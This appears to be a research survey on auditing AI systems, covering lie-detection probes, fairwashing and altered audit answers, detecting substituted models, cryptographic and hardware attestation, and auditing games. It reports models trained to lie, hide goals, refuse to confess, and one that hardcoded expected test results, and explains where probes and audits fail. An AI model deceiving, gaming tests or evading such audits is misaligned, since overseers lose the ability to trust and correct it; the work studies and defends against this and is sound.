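**Detecting falsified answers.** A dishonest developer could answer a query with the model's response to a different input. To study this, Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a substitute input that resembled the original but produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. A probe that saw only yes-or-no outputs had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it.

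Averaged over the amounts of data and compute, access to the raw number behind the yes-or-no answer raised the score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

These gains depend on how the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes without matching their confidence, the raw number alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly, because the substitutes were close to the model's borderline between yes and no. A developer that forged a consistent set of activations would be harder to catch than the one in the experiment, which passed on the real activations for the wrong input.

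**Detecting lies.** For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying replies. Each model had to judge whether a simple statement was true, and was sometimes told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The largest probes had these average AUROCs across the four models:

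| What the probe could use | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain came from giving the probe access to a first hidden layer. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But the 0.90 result also used word probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. An examiner with only the replies would reach 0.86. Probe size mattered little, since a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

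The averages also hide large differences between models. On Qwen, an examiner with 3,000 transcripts but no access to a hidden layer scored 0.88, while one with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer scored 0.98. On Gemma both scored 0.93, and on Mistral the examiner without the hidden layer did better, scoring 0.88 against 0.85. A rule about access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

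### When more access made detection worse

The scores in the table are for the kinds of lies the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on models that denied knowing an answer when the user stated a harmful purpose, gave such a user the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, or falsely described their own character. With 3,000 transcripts and access to all six layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lies used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

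For the multiple-choice lies, deeper access sometimes lowered the score. On Llama it fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the layers, and on Mistral from 0.56 to 0.47, so the probes did no better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The word probabilities were summarised in eight general numbers, whereas a hidden layer contains far more detail that may be specific to one kind of lie.

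One such detail could be the instruction to deceive. The probes were not given it, but it was in the models' context when they computed their activations. A probe might therefore learn to detect that a model has been told to lie, and miss a pharmacy assistant that misleads parents without being told to. More training data could make a probe rely more on this detail. That could explain why, for probes with access to hidden layers, scores on new lies fell by 0.015 to 0.028 on average as the number of transcripts rose from 100 to 3,000. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

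These results are not a good argument for withholding internals. Access to all the layers gave a higher score than the replies alone in all eight combinations of model and new lie type, although some scores were still close to chance. On Mistral's denials of knowledge, for example, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.68. An examiner who asks for activations should also ask for examples of the kinds of lie that the claim covers, and test the probe on kinds it wasn't trained on.

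It is unclear how far these figures apply to real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and the third used lies from a benchmark rather than from ordinary use. The auditor could not use gradients, train the model further or see the original training data in any of the tasks, so the value of that access remains unmeasured. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources.

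### Matching access to the claim

Charnock and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can't replace one another. In their example, an examiner with black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor even with the full training data and documentation. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes trade access for data or compute. Their results suggest that this trade works when the outputs contain some of the evidence. More queries improved the fairness estimate because every output contained some, but 1,400 queries per model did not make up for the lack of access in the case of the falsified answers, where the outputs contained none.

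An examiner should therefore first work out where to find evidence about the claim. The table does this for claims about the pharmacy assistant and gives the least access that could support each one, assuming the examiner has the right version of the system. Refuting a claim may require less access.

| Claim | Least access that could support it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely recommends an overdose when customers misspell a drug's name | Black-box access, and chat logs from which to draw questions | The claim is about outputs, so more queries give a better estimate |
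| Ten testers using only the chat window cannot obtain an overdose recommendation in 40 hours each | Black-box access to the product as sold | The claim limits the attackers to this access |
| It resists attackers who have stolen the weights | White-box access, including gradients and further training | Such attackers could use methods that black-box testers cannot |
| It treats two groups of customers alike | Black-box access, with many queries for each group | The difference lies in the outputs, and internals added little in the fairness task |
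| It rarely contradicts its own settled answers | Black-box access, and control of the shop's instructions | The examiner must ask with and without the instruction to promote a product |
| It does not assert what it internally represents as false | Activations from at least one hidden layer, and labelled examples of relevant lies | Consistent lies can pass a test of outputs, and probes often miss unfamiliar kinds of lie |
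| Its reported answers are responses to the examiner's own questions | Raw scores or activations | Yes-or-no outputs alone did no better than chance in the falsification task |
| The firm trained it only on licensed documents | All training data, licences and training logs, and interviews with staff | The finished model keeps only traces of its training and none of the licences |
| The firm completes a safety review before each release | Dated records, and interviews with staff | The model contains no record of when the review took place |

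## Confirming that the system examined is the system in use

Suppose the pharmacy assistant answers all 5,000 painkiller questions without recommending an overdose. This result is good evidence about whichever system produced the answers. But if the firm sent the examiner's questions to a more cautious model than the one its customers use, the examiner has learned nothing about the product, and asking another 5,000 questions would not help.

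Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaves differently under test, because their software detected when they were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory's instruments worked properly. The discrepancy was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

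An AI developer can make the system examined differ from the system in use in three ways. It can give the examiner a different model, keep the same model but alter the answers the examiner receives, or change the system after the audit.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, reported by Reuters in 2025, that resembles giving auditors altered answers. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. It had not introduced systematic filtering, so the regulators' searches gave a false impression of compliance.

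Developers update their systems all the time, so a system can change after an audit without any dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds.

### Fairwashing

Researchers have studied altered evidence most closely in fairness audits. They call it fairwashing when a developer presents an unfair system to an auditor as fair. The term comes from *Fairwashing* (2019), which dealt with misleading explanations. For example, a bank that refuses loans partly because of race might give the auditor a simple model that reproduces most of its decisions from income alone.

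Even an honest explanation can look like fairwashing. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved that a simple model trained to imitate an unfair one will normally understate the unfairness because it imitates imperfectly. They therefore look for deceit in how the imitation's errors differ between groups. In their tests, a company trying to evade this check could not get the apparent gap between groups below 10 percentage points.

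Researchers now also use the term for altering a system's answers during an audit, which takes surprisingly few changes. Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number as

m ≥ (d − ε) · n

where d is the true gap between the groups' acceptance rates, ε the largest gap the auditor allows, and n the size of the smaller group in the audit. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, a developer whose gap is 0.01 above the limit needs to change only two answers.

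*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor cannot detect such changes if the developer's test interface is the only source of evidence. The developer knows the questions and the formula for the gap, so it can work out whether any set of answers would pass. If a passing set exists, the developer can send it, and a fair and honest model could have given the same answers. If no set would pass, every developer would fail, so the audit could not tell fair systems from unfair ones. Asking more questions does not help, because the developer can alter those answers too.

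### Evidence the developer does not control

An auditor can get around this result by knowing in advance what believable answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works only if the auditor keeps that knowledge secret. Let B be the set of models the auditor would find believable and F the set of fair models. A developer who knows B can answer as a model in B ∩ F would, so the answers look both honest and fair.

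One simulation gave an auditor a private set of cases with known outcomes. The auditor suspected the developer of altering answers if too many of them disagreed with those outcomes. In tests on US census records and photographs of celebrities, developers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Increasing the audit to 5,000 cases reduced the difference they could hide to zero on only one task, recognising a smile. Honest models perform similarly well on that task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on disagreements. On tasks where honest models make more mistakes, the auditor could mistake altered answers for ordinary errors.

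Knowing the correct answers would not help the examiner check the painkiller claim. A developer can hide overdose advice by giving the examiner correct answers, whereas hiding unfairness often requires giving some wrong ones. The examiner therefore needs evidence of what the assistant tells customers.

The 2023 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues uses a second source of this kind, such as records from the public interface. The two sources rarely match perfectly. The public records might omit a person's gender, for example, so that the auditor has to guess it from the name. If the matching is right with probability p, an honest developer will produce apparent mismatches at a rate of 1 − p. If the developer alters a share γ of its answers, the rate rises to

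γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

With a matching accuracy p of 0.942, an auditor who checks 100 records should see about 6 mismatches from an honest developer and about 15 from one that altered 10% of its answers. In an experiment on census data with the same matching accuracy, an auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. The auditor must measure p independently, because a developer that supplied the figure could understate it and pass off altered answers as matching errors.

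For the pharmacy assistant, examiners could ask questions through ordinary customer accounts, or use the chat logs if the shop rather than the firm keeps them. They would compare how often the assistant recommends an overdose in each source, rather than its exact wording, which may vary anyway. They should also choose the conversations themselves. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a developer can publish a selection of its real decisions that looks fair and that statistical tests struggle to distinguish from a random sample.

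Godinot and colleagues take another approach, which is to hide the audit questions in a larger pool. The developer answers the whole pool and fixes its answers cryptographically. The auditor then reads a random part of the pool through private information retrieval, a method of looking up entries without revealing which ones. A few of them are control questions, whose ordinary answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from the public interface. If the developer altered m of N answers, the chance that at least one of k control questions exposes it is

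1 − (1 − qm/N)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a control question. In the earlier example, with two altered answers out of 400, five control questions and q = 0.8, the chance is only 2%. If the 400 questions come from a balanced pool of 2,000, the formula in the paper gives 220 altered answers for a developer that wants a 95% chance of passing. The chance of exposure is then 37%.

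The improvement may be smaller in practice, because that formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and a clever developer might need fewer. In calculations for three real datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But on a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 control questions.

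### Detecting a different model

Customers usually reach a large model through an API, which accepts a prompt over the internet and returns text, so they cannot see which model wrote the reply. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found them in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, where each endpoint offers one named model. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to chosen prompts with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API but only about 37% through the unofficial ones. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model ran, not proof.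 Their figures also describe unofficial resellers, so they provide little evidence about established providers.

Smaller differences between models are harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models from compressed versions that store the weights less precisely and cost less to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much, because a provider can instruct it to give a different one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

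Detection has since improved for auditors who have the weights of the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026), published in October, presents a test for providers that divert only some requests to a cheaper model. The difficulty is that honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which changes its replies. The auditor passes each reply through the claimed model and calculates

z = (S − E) / σ

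where S measures how surprising the reply's words are to that model, E is the surprise it would expect from its own replies, and σ is the standard deviation. A reply with S = 60, E = 42 and σ = 5 has a score of 3.6.

The auditor then adjusts the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This largely removes shifts that affect every reply, such as those caused by an honest provider's settings, but leaves any group of individual replies that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The test raises an alarm if more replies score above 3 than honest settings would normally produce.

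When a provider diverted 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching it in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. At each of 26 honest endpoints, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. There the test never caught a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. In *API-TAIL*'s comparisons, two older tests, including the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught none of the 10% substitutions.

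*AgentProv* (2026) examines which software tools a model chooses, rather than the text it writes. Its test detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models. The paper also found that standing instructions added by an honest provider can cause false positives in text-based tests. The 6.9% figure for *API-TAIL* does not cover that case, because it excludes endpoints known to add such instructions.

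All these tests need a trusted reference. If only the firm has the pharmacy assistant's weights, it could supply the wrong reference as easily as the wrong product. The falsification experiment by Goyal and colleagues showed that yes-or-no answers alone may contain no trace of the deception.

### Tying an answer to the weights

A cryptographic commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. In the simplest version, the firm runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Changing even one weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that produce the same string. But a commitment doesn't show that the firm uses those weights to answer questions.

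A zero-knowledge proof can establish this connection, by showing that the committed weights, applied to a particular question, produced a particular answer. In ZkAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the firm writes the whole calculation as whole numbers that must satisfy fixed equations. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, for example, it needs a remainder r such that

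2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 7/3, this becomes 17 = 6b + r, and only b = 2 with r = 5 fits. A firm that claimed the answer was 3 would need a remainder of −1, which is not allowed. The examiner can check that all the equations hold without seeing the numbers.

Secure hardware can connect the system examined to the system in use with fewer resources. The firm runs the model in a secure enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation can cover both the main processor and the graphics chips that run large models, with encrypted links between them.

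Suppose an examiner asks the pharmacy assistant whether an adult with a bad headache may take a double dose. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol for secure hardware that would handle the question roughly as follows:

1. Before the audit, the firm publishes the hash of the weights of version 3.2.
2. The hardware starts a published piece of software and creates an encryption key. It signs a statement that contains the key and the hash of the software.
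3. The examiner checks the signature, compares the software's hash with the published one, and uses the key to encrypt the question.
4. The firm loads the encrypted weights. The hardware hashes them and stops if the result differs from the hash published in step 1.
5. The model answers the question. The hardware returns the answer with a signed record that links it to the question and the hash of the weights.
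6. When a customer later asks a question, the hardware returns the same kind of record. If the hash of the weights matches, the examiner and the customer received answers from the same weights.

Without the last step, the firm could pass the audit and install another model the next day.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the firm would run the model on its own machines and send the answer with a proof, which the examiner would check against the commitment. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of the model and links them with hashes of the values that pass between layers, so the firm can produce the proofs in parallel. The examiner must still check that the commitment belongs to the announced model, because a firm could produce a valid proof about the wrong one.

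Both methods leave a loophole if the model's output is partly random. The firm could generate ten answers, each with valid evidence, and return the safest. The examiner could close this loophole by supplying the random numbers that the model uses and having the evidence cover them too.

### Costs and trust

Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. ZkAudit took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision, to prove one training step on one image for MobileNet v2, a classifier with a few million weights. An examiner could verify the proof in about 10 milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports how a later system, zkLLM, performed on a language model roughly 2,000 times larger, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion weights.

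| Method | Model | Cost of producing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, checking whether a recommender system suppresses an item | Small recommender system | $10.59 for an estimate within 1 percentage point |
| ZkAudit, checking training images for copyrighted work | Image classifier, 1,020 training images | $108 |
| zkLLM, proving one run of the model | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388.3 seconds; 2.36 seconds to verify |
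| *zkLLMPoT*, checking a piece of training | 0.125 to 13 billion weights | 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, partly interpolated |
| Secure hardware, from Schnabl and colleagues | Compressed Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip |

At 388.3 seconds each, 5,000 proofs would take more than 22 days on one machine, and a long answer might require more than one run of the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still judged that such proofs take too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* reduces the work by committing to all the values the model computes and revealing only those along selected paths. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. The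 protocol is also closer to a spot check than a proof of the whole calculation.

Secure hardware is expensive in the table mostly because the model was run on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only the cryptography, and secure hardware where they will trust its maker. For the pharmacy, a sensible compromise would be to attest every answer and demand zero-knowledge proofs for a small random sample.

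Attestation assumes that the hardware is secure, which may not hold. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its signing keys. Someone with that secret could forge attestations. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware to attest properties of large models, explicitly leaves out physical attacks, such as tampering with the connections between chips, which a firm under audit could attempt if it owns the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, which makes forgery harder but gives thieves more chances to steal the weights, since a single broken system could leak them.

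### What the hash leaves open

A matching hash covers only the components the firm included in it. If the firm commits only to the weights, every record will still match even after configuration drift. The commitment for the painkiller claim should therefore cover all the components the claim names, and the attested software should include the code that connects them.

Even then, the evidence establishes only which system answered, so the claim about that system could still be false. If the assistant recommends a triple dose, the attestation for that answer is still valid. Identical software can also behave differently in tests and in use, because a model may detect that it is being tested. The examiner still needs a sound test of the claim, but can now be more confident about which system is being tested.

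## Testing an inspection method before relying on its result

An examiner who has the right system and full access to its internals can still reach a false conclusion if the inspection method is unreliable. Many interpretability methods return a plausible result, such as a highlighted region or a named feature, even when there is nothing to find. Before using a method's results as evidence, an examiner should test the method in two ways. The first is to run controls to check whether it gives the same result on a network that has learned nothing, or whether a much simpler method would do as well. The second is to try it on a model in which someone has deliberately planted a fault.

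### Random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two controls for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's classification. The first control is to replace a trained model's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. A map that reflects what the model has learned should change as this happens. The second is to shuffle the labels on the training images, train a new model that can only memorise them, and compare its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

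Maps based on plain gradients and maps from a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, yet they looked convincing because they traced the outline of the object in the picture. An edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model, produced very similar images. A radiologist who relied on such a map would see the edges in a scan but learn nothing about why the model had diagnosed a disease.

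The outcome of such a test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weights test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these images. An examiner should therefore run controls on the kind of input the claim covers, because a method that passed or failed on other inputs may not do the same on these.

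Probes on language models can mislead in much the same way as a brain scan did in a 2009 experiment, which gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its title. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

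The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could tell positive from negative ones better than chance, although the network itself had learned nothing. A likely reason is that even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to associate the activations for "terrible" with negative sentences.

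### Shuffled labels

Suppose an examiner wants a probe that detects when the pharmacy assistant is lying. The examiner trains one probe on each of the model's 40 layers, tests them all on 20 lies and 20 honest answers kept out of training, and reports the best, which has an AUROC of 0.72. The best of 40 probes will usually beat 0.5, the chance level for a single probe, by luck alone, so a score above 0.5 doesn't show that the reported probe detects lies.

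To find out how much luck contributes, the examiner shuffles the labels "lie" and "honest" among all the answers and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer. The labels no longer have any connection with lying, so a high score can only be luck. After doing this 20 times, the examiner calculates

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffled runs and k the number that scored at least as high as the real one. If three shuffled runs reached 0.72, then p = 4/21, or 0.19. A score of 0.72 would therefore be unremarkable even if the activations held no information about lying.

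The examiner then tests on 200 lies and 200 honest answers. This time the best probe scores 0.71 and no shuffled run scores above 0.60, so p = 1/21, or 0.048. The score is slightly lower, but it is much better evidence. With B shuffled runs, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so, as *The Dead Salmons* points out, 20 runs are just enough to get below the customary 0.05. More runs would allow a stricter threshold, and they take little compute because the examiner can reuse the recorded activations.

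Passing this test shows only that the activations contain information about lying. The probe on the random BERT model could pass it too, so the examiner should also train a probe on a copy of the assistant's network with random weights. If that probe scores 0.66, most of the apparent success comes from the wording of the answers, and what the assistant learned adds only 0.05. It is also useful to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, because a probe that does no better does not justify access to the activations.

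### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a complete list of the features inside a real model, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 3,200 features they defined themselves, with about 20 active at a time. They made some features much more common than others, as in real models.

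All four autoencoder designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Missing rare features is a particular problem for an examiner, because a dangerous behaviour may depend on a feature that is seldom active.

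Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from two openly available language models. They compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One baseline kept every feature's direction fixed, and another fixed the patterns that determine when each feature is active. In the third, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to where they began. The main results were:

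| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline scores were high partly because each autoencoder had more than 70,000 features, so some were bound to match a given concept by chance.

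The third baseline did particularly well, but it was not very random. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room for learning. With fully fixed directions, the score for changing one fact was 0.57–0.62, below the ordinary autoencoder's 0.72–0.74. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict against autoencoders. Good overall scores are therefore weak evidence for any particular feature, and an examiner who wants to base a finding on a "deception" feature needs to test that feature itself.

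### Changing the supposed mechanism

A probe may pass all these controls and still read information that the model never uses. To test for this, an examiner can remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If d is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

x − (x · d) d

where x · d is calculated in the same way as the bridge probe's score. In that model with two activations, removing the bridge direction (1, 0) from (2.5, 4) leaves (0, 4).

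Suppose the pharmacy assistant normally warns parents about an unsuitable cough syrup in 90% of its answers, and removing the direction that seems to represent "unsuitable for children" reduces this to 30%. The examiner should also try random changes of the same size, because almost any damage to the activations could affect the answers. If the random changes leave the rate near 90%, the direction probably matters. The examiner should then check that removing the direction doesn't change answers about unrelated matters, such as opening hours. If it does, the direction does more than its label suggests.

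A causal test can miss a route that a model uses to produce an output. If the model has several independent routes to the same output, blocking one may have no visible effect because another compensates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main weakness of causal methods. A test can also make the opposite error, because replacing some activations can switch on a route that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers have found causal explanations for the behaviour of random networks too. The table above includes a causal test, changing one fact, that a random baseline passed as easily as the real autoencoder.

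Some researchers would attribute these faults to particular methods and expect better ones to correct them. *The Dead Salmons* responds that many of the corrections so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe size, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. In an audit, an examiner can likewise use an untested method to decide where to look, provided that the finding itself rests on stronger evidence.

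### Repeating the result and predicting new ones

Two competent analysts may make different choices about data, thresholds or software and reach different conclusions about the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a way to measure this for claims about circuits, which are groups of connected components that supposedly carry out a task. The analyst lists in advance every choice that a competent person could defend, runs all the combinations, and reports

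π* = max n_c / N

where N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that lead to conclusion c. If 15 of 24 analyses point to the same circuit and no other circuit gets more, π* is about 0.63, and an examiner who requires 90% agreement would reject the claim. The attraction for a regulator is that it need not decide which analysis is correct. The paper tested the idea on only one model and one task, however, so it is unclear how much agreement is normal.

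Agreement between analyses also cannot expose a mistake they all share. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could serve as a kind of evaluation if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To show why claims must be predictive, they describe a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a neuron that is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the data is a man, the neuron might represent doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or it might represent men. Both explanations are falsifiable, and both will fit more data of the same kind. They differ only in their predictions for new cases, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

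Prediction is especially relevant to verification because a claim about a product covers questions that nobody has asked it yet. An examiner who believes that a certain direction causes the pharmacy assistant to mislead parents could use that direction to predict which of 100 new questions will produce a false answer, and record those predictions before asking the questions.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three conditions, and none clearly meets all of them. They consider probes reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. They rate autoencoders as not reproducible, partly because the features depend on the data used to find them. In one case they cite, researchers identified a refusal feature in chats that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the better rating for probes is somewhat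 hard to reconcile with the random BERT result, since a probe can give consistent results that are wrong about what the model has learned.

### Planting a fault

Controls can expose a bad method, but they do not measure how often a good one will find a real fault. That requires testing the method on models whose faults are already known. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

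Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind at Anthropic in 2025, with four human teams. The planted fault was based on a real weakness in how companies train language models. Developers often use a reward model, a second AI system that scores the language model's answers, and the language model can learn to produce answers that score well instead of answers that serve the user. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreates the fault in Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, and describes how it was built. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. Further training taught it to exploit most of these quirks, and a final stage taught it not to admit this.

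The replication left five quirks out of the second stage. The finished model exploited those as well, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits. This check matters because, in an auditing game, failing to find a fault counts against the examiners only if the model really has it.

Three of the four teams in the original game discovered the hidden aim. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable in one respect. The study's sparse autoencoder had been trained partly on the invented documents about the quirks, and an examiner without that training data could not build one like it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard autoencoder instead. They found a feature that was active when the model exploited a quirk, but in the unmodified model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text. They did not run a game of their own,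 so they do not know whether a team would have recognised what the feature meant.

Some of the original techniques did not transfer to the replication. In the original study, asking the model to continue a third-person description of "the assistant" revealed something about the quirks in 11.4% of attempts, and asking it to write the user's next message did so in 1.2%. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the replication.

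### AuditBench

Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, each in four versions of Llama 3.3. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and two from example conversations. One model in each pair received weaker training against confessing, and the other received stronger training.

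The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. It could always chat with the model, and 12 of the configurations added one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, since an examiner who reported ten suspicions to a developer, nine of them false, would not be very helpful.

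| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and text completion with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Chat, and writing the user's messages, with prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and supplying the start of the reply, with prompts by a second model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
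| Chat, and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are all black-box. Text completion, for example, has the model continue raw text outside the chat format in which it learned to keep its secret. These three techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the benefit came from having a second model produce many varied prompts.

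White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Even where white-box tools helped, the best black-box tool did far better, with a success rate of 86.6%. Part of its lead may be an artefact, because the tool makes a model continue documents and these models had learned their behaviour from documents.

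Several of the tools had produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them without the agent. They call the difference a tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes:

- **Neglect.** In two-thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could supply the start of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.
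- **Distraction.** Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat.
- **Failure to form the right hypothesis.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

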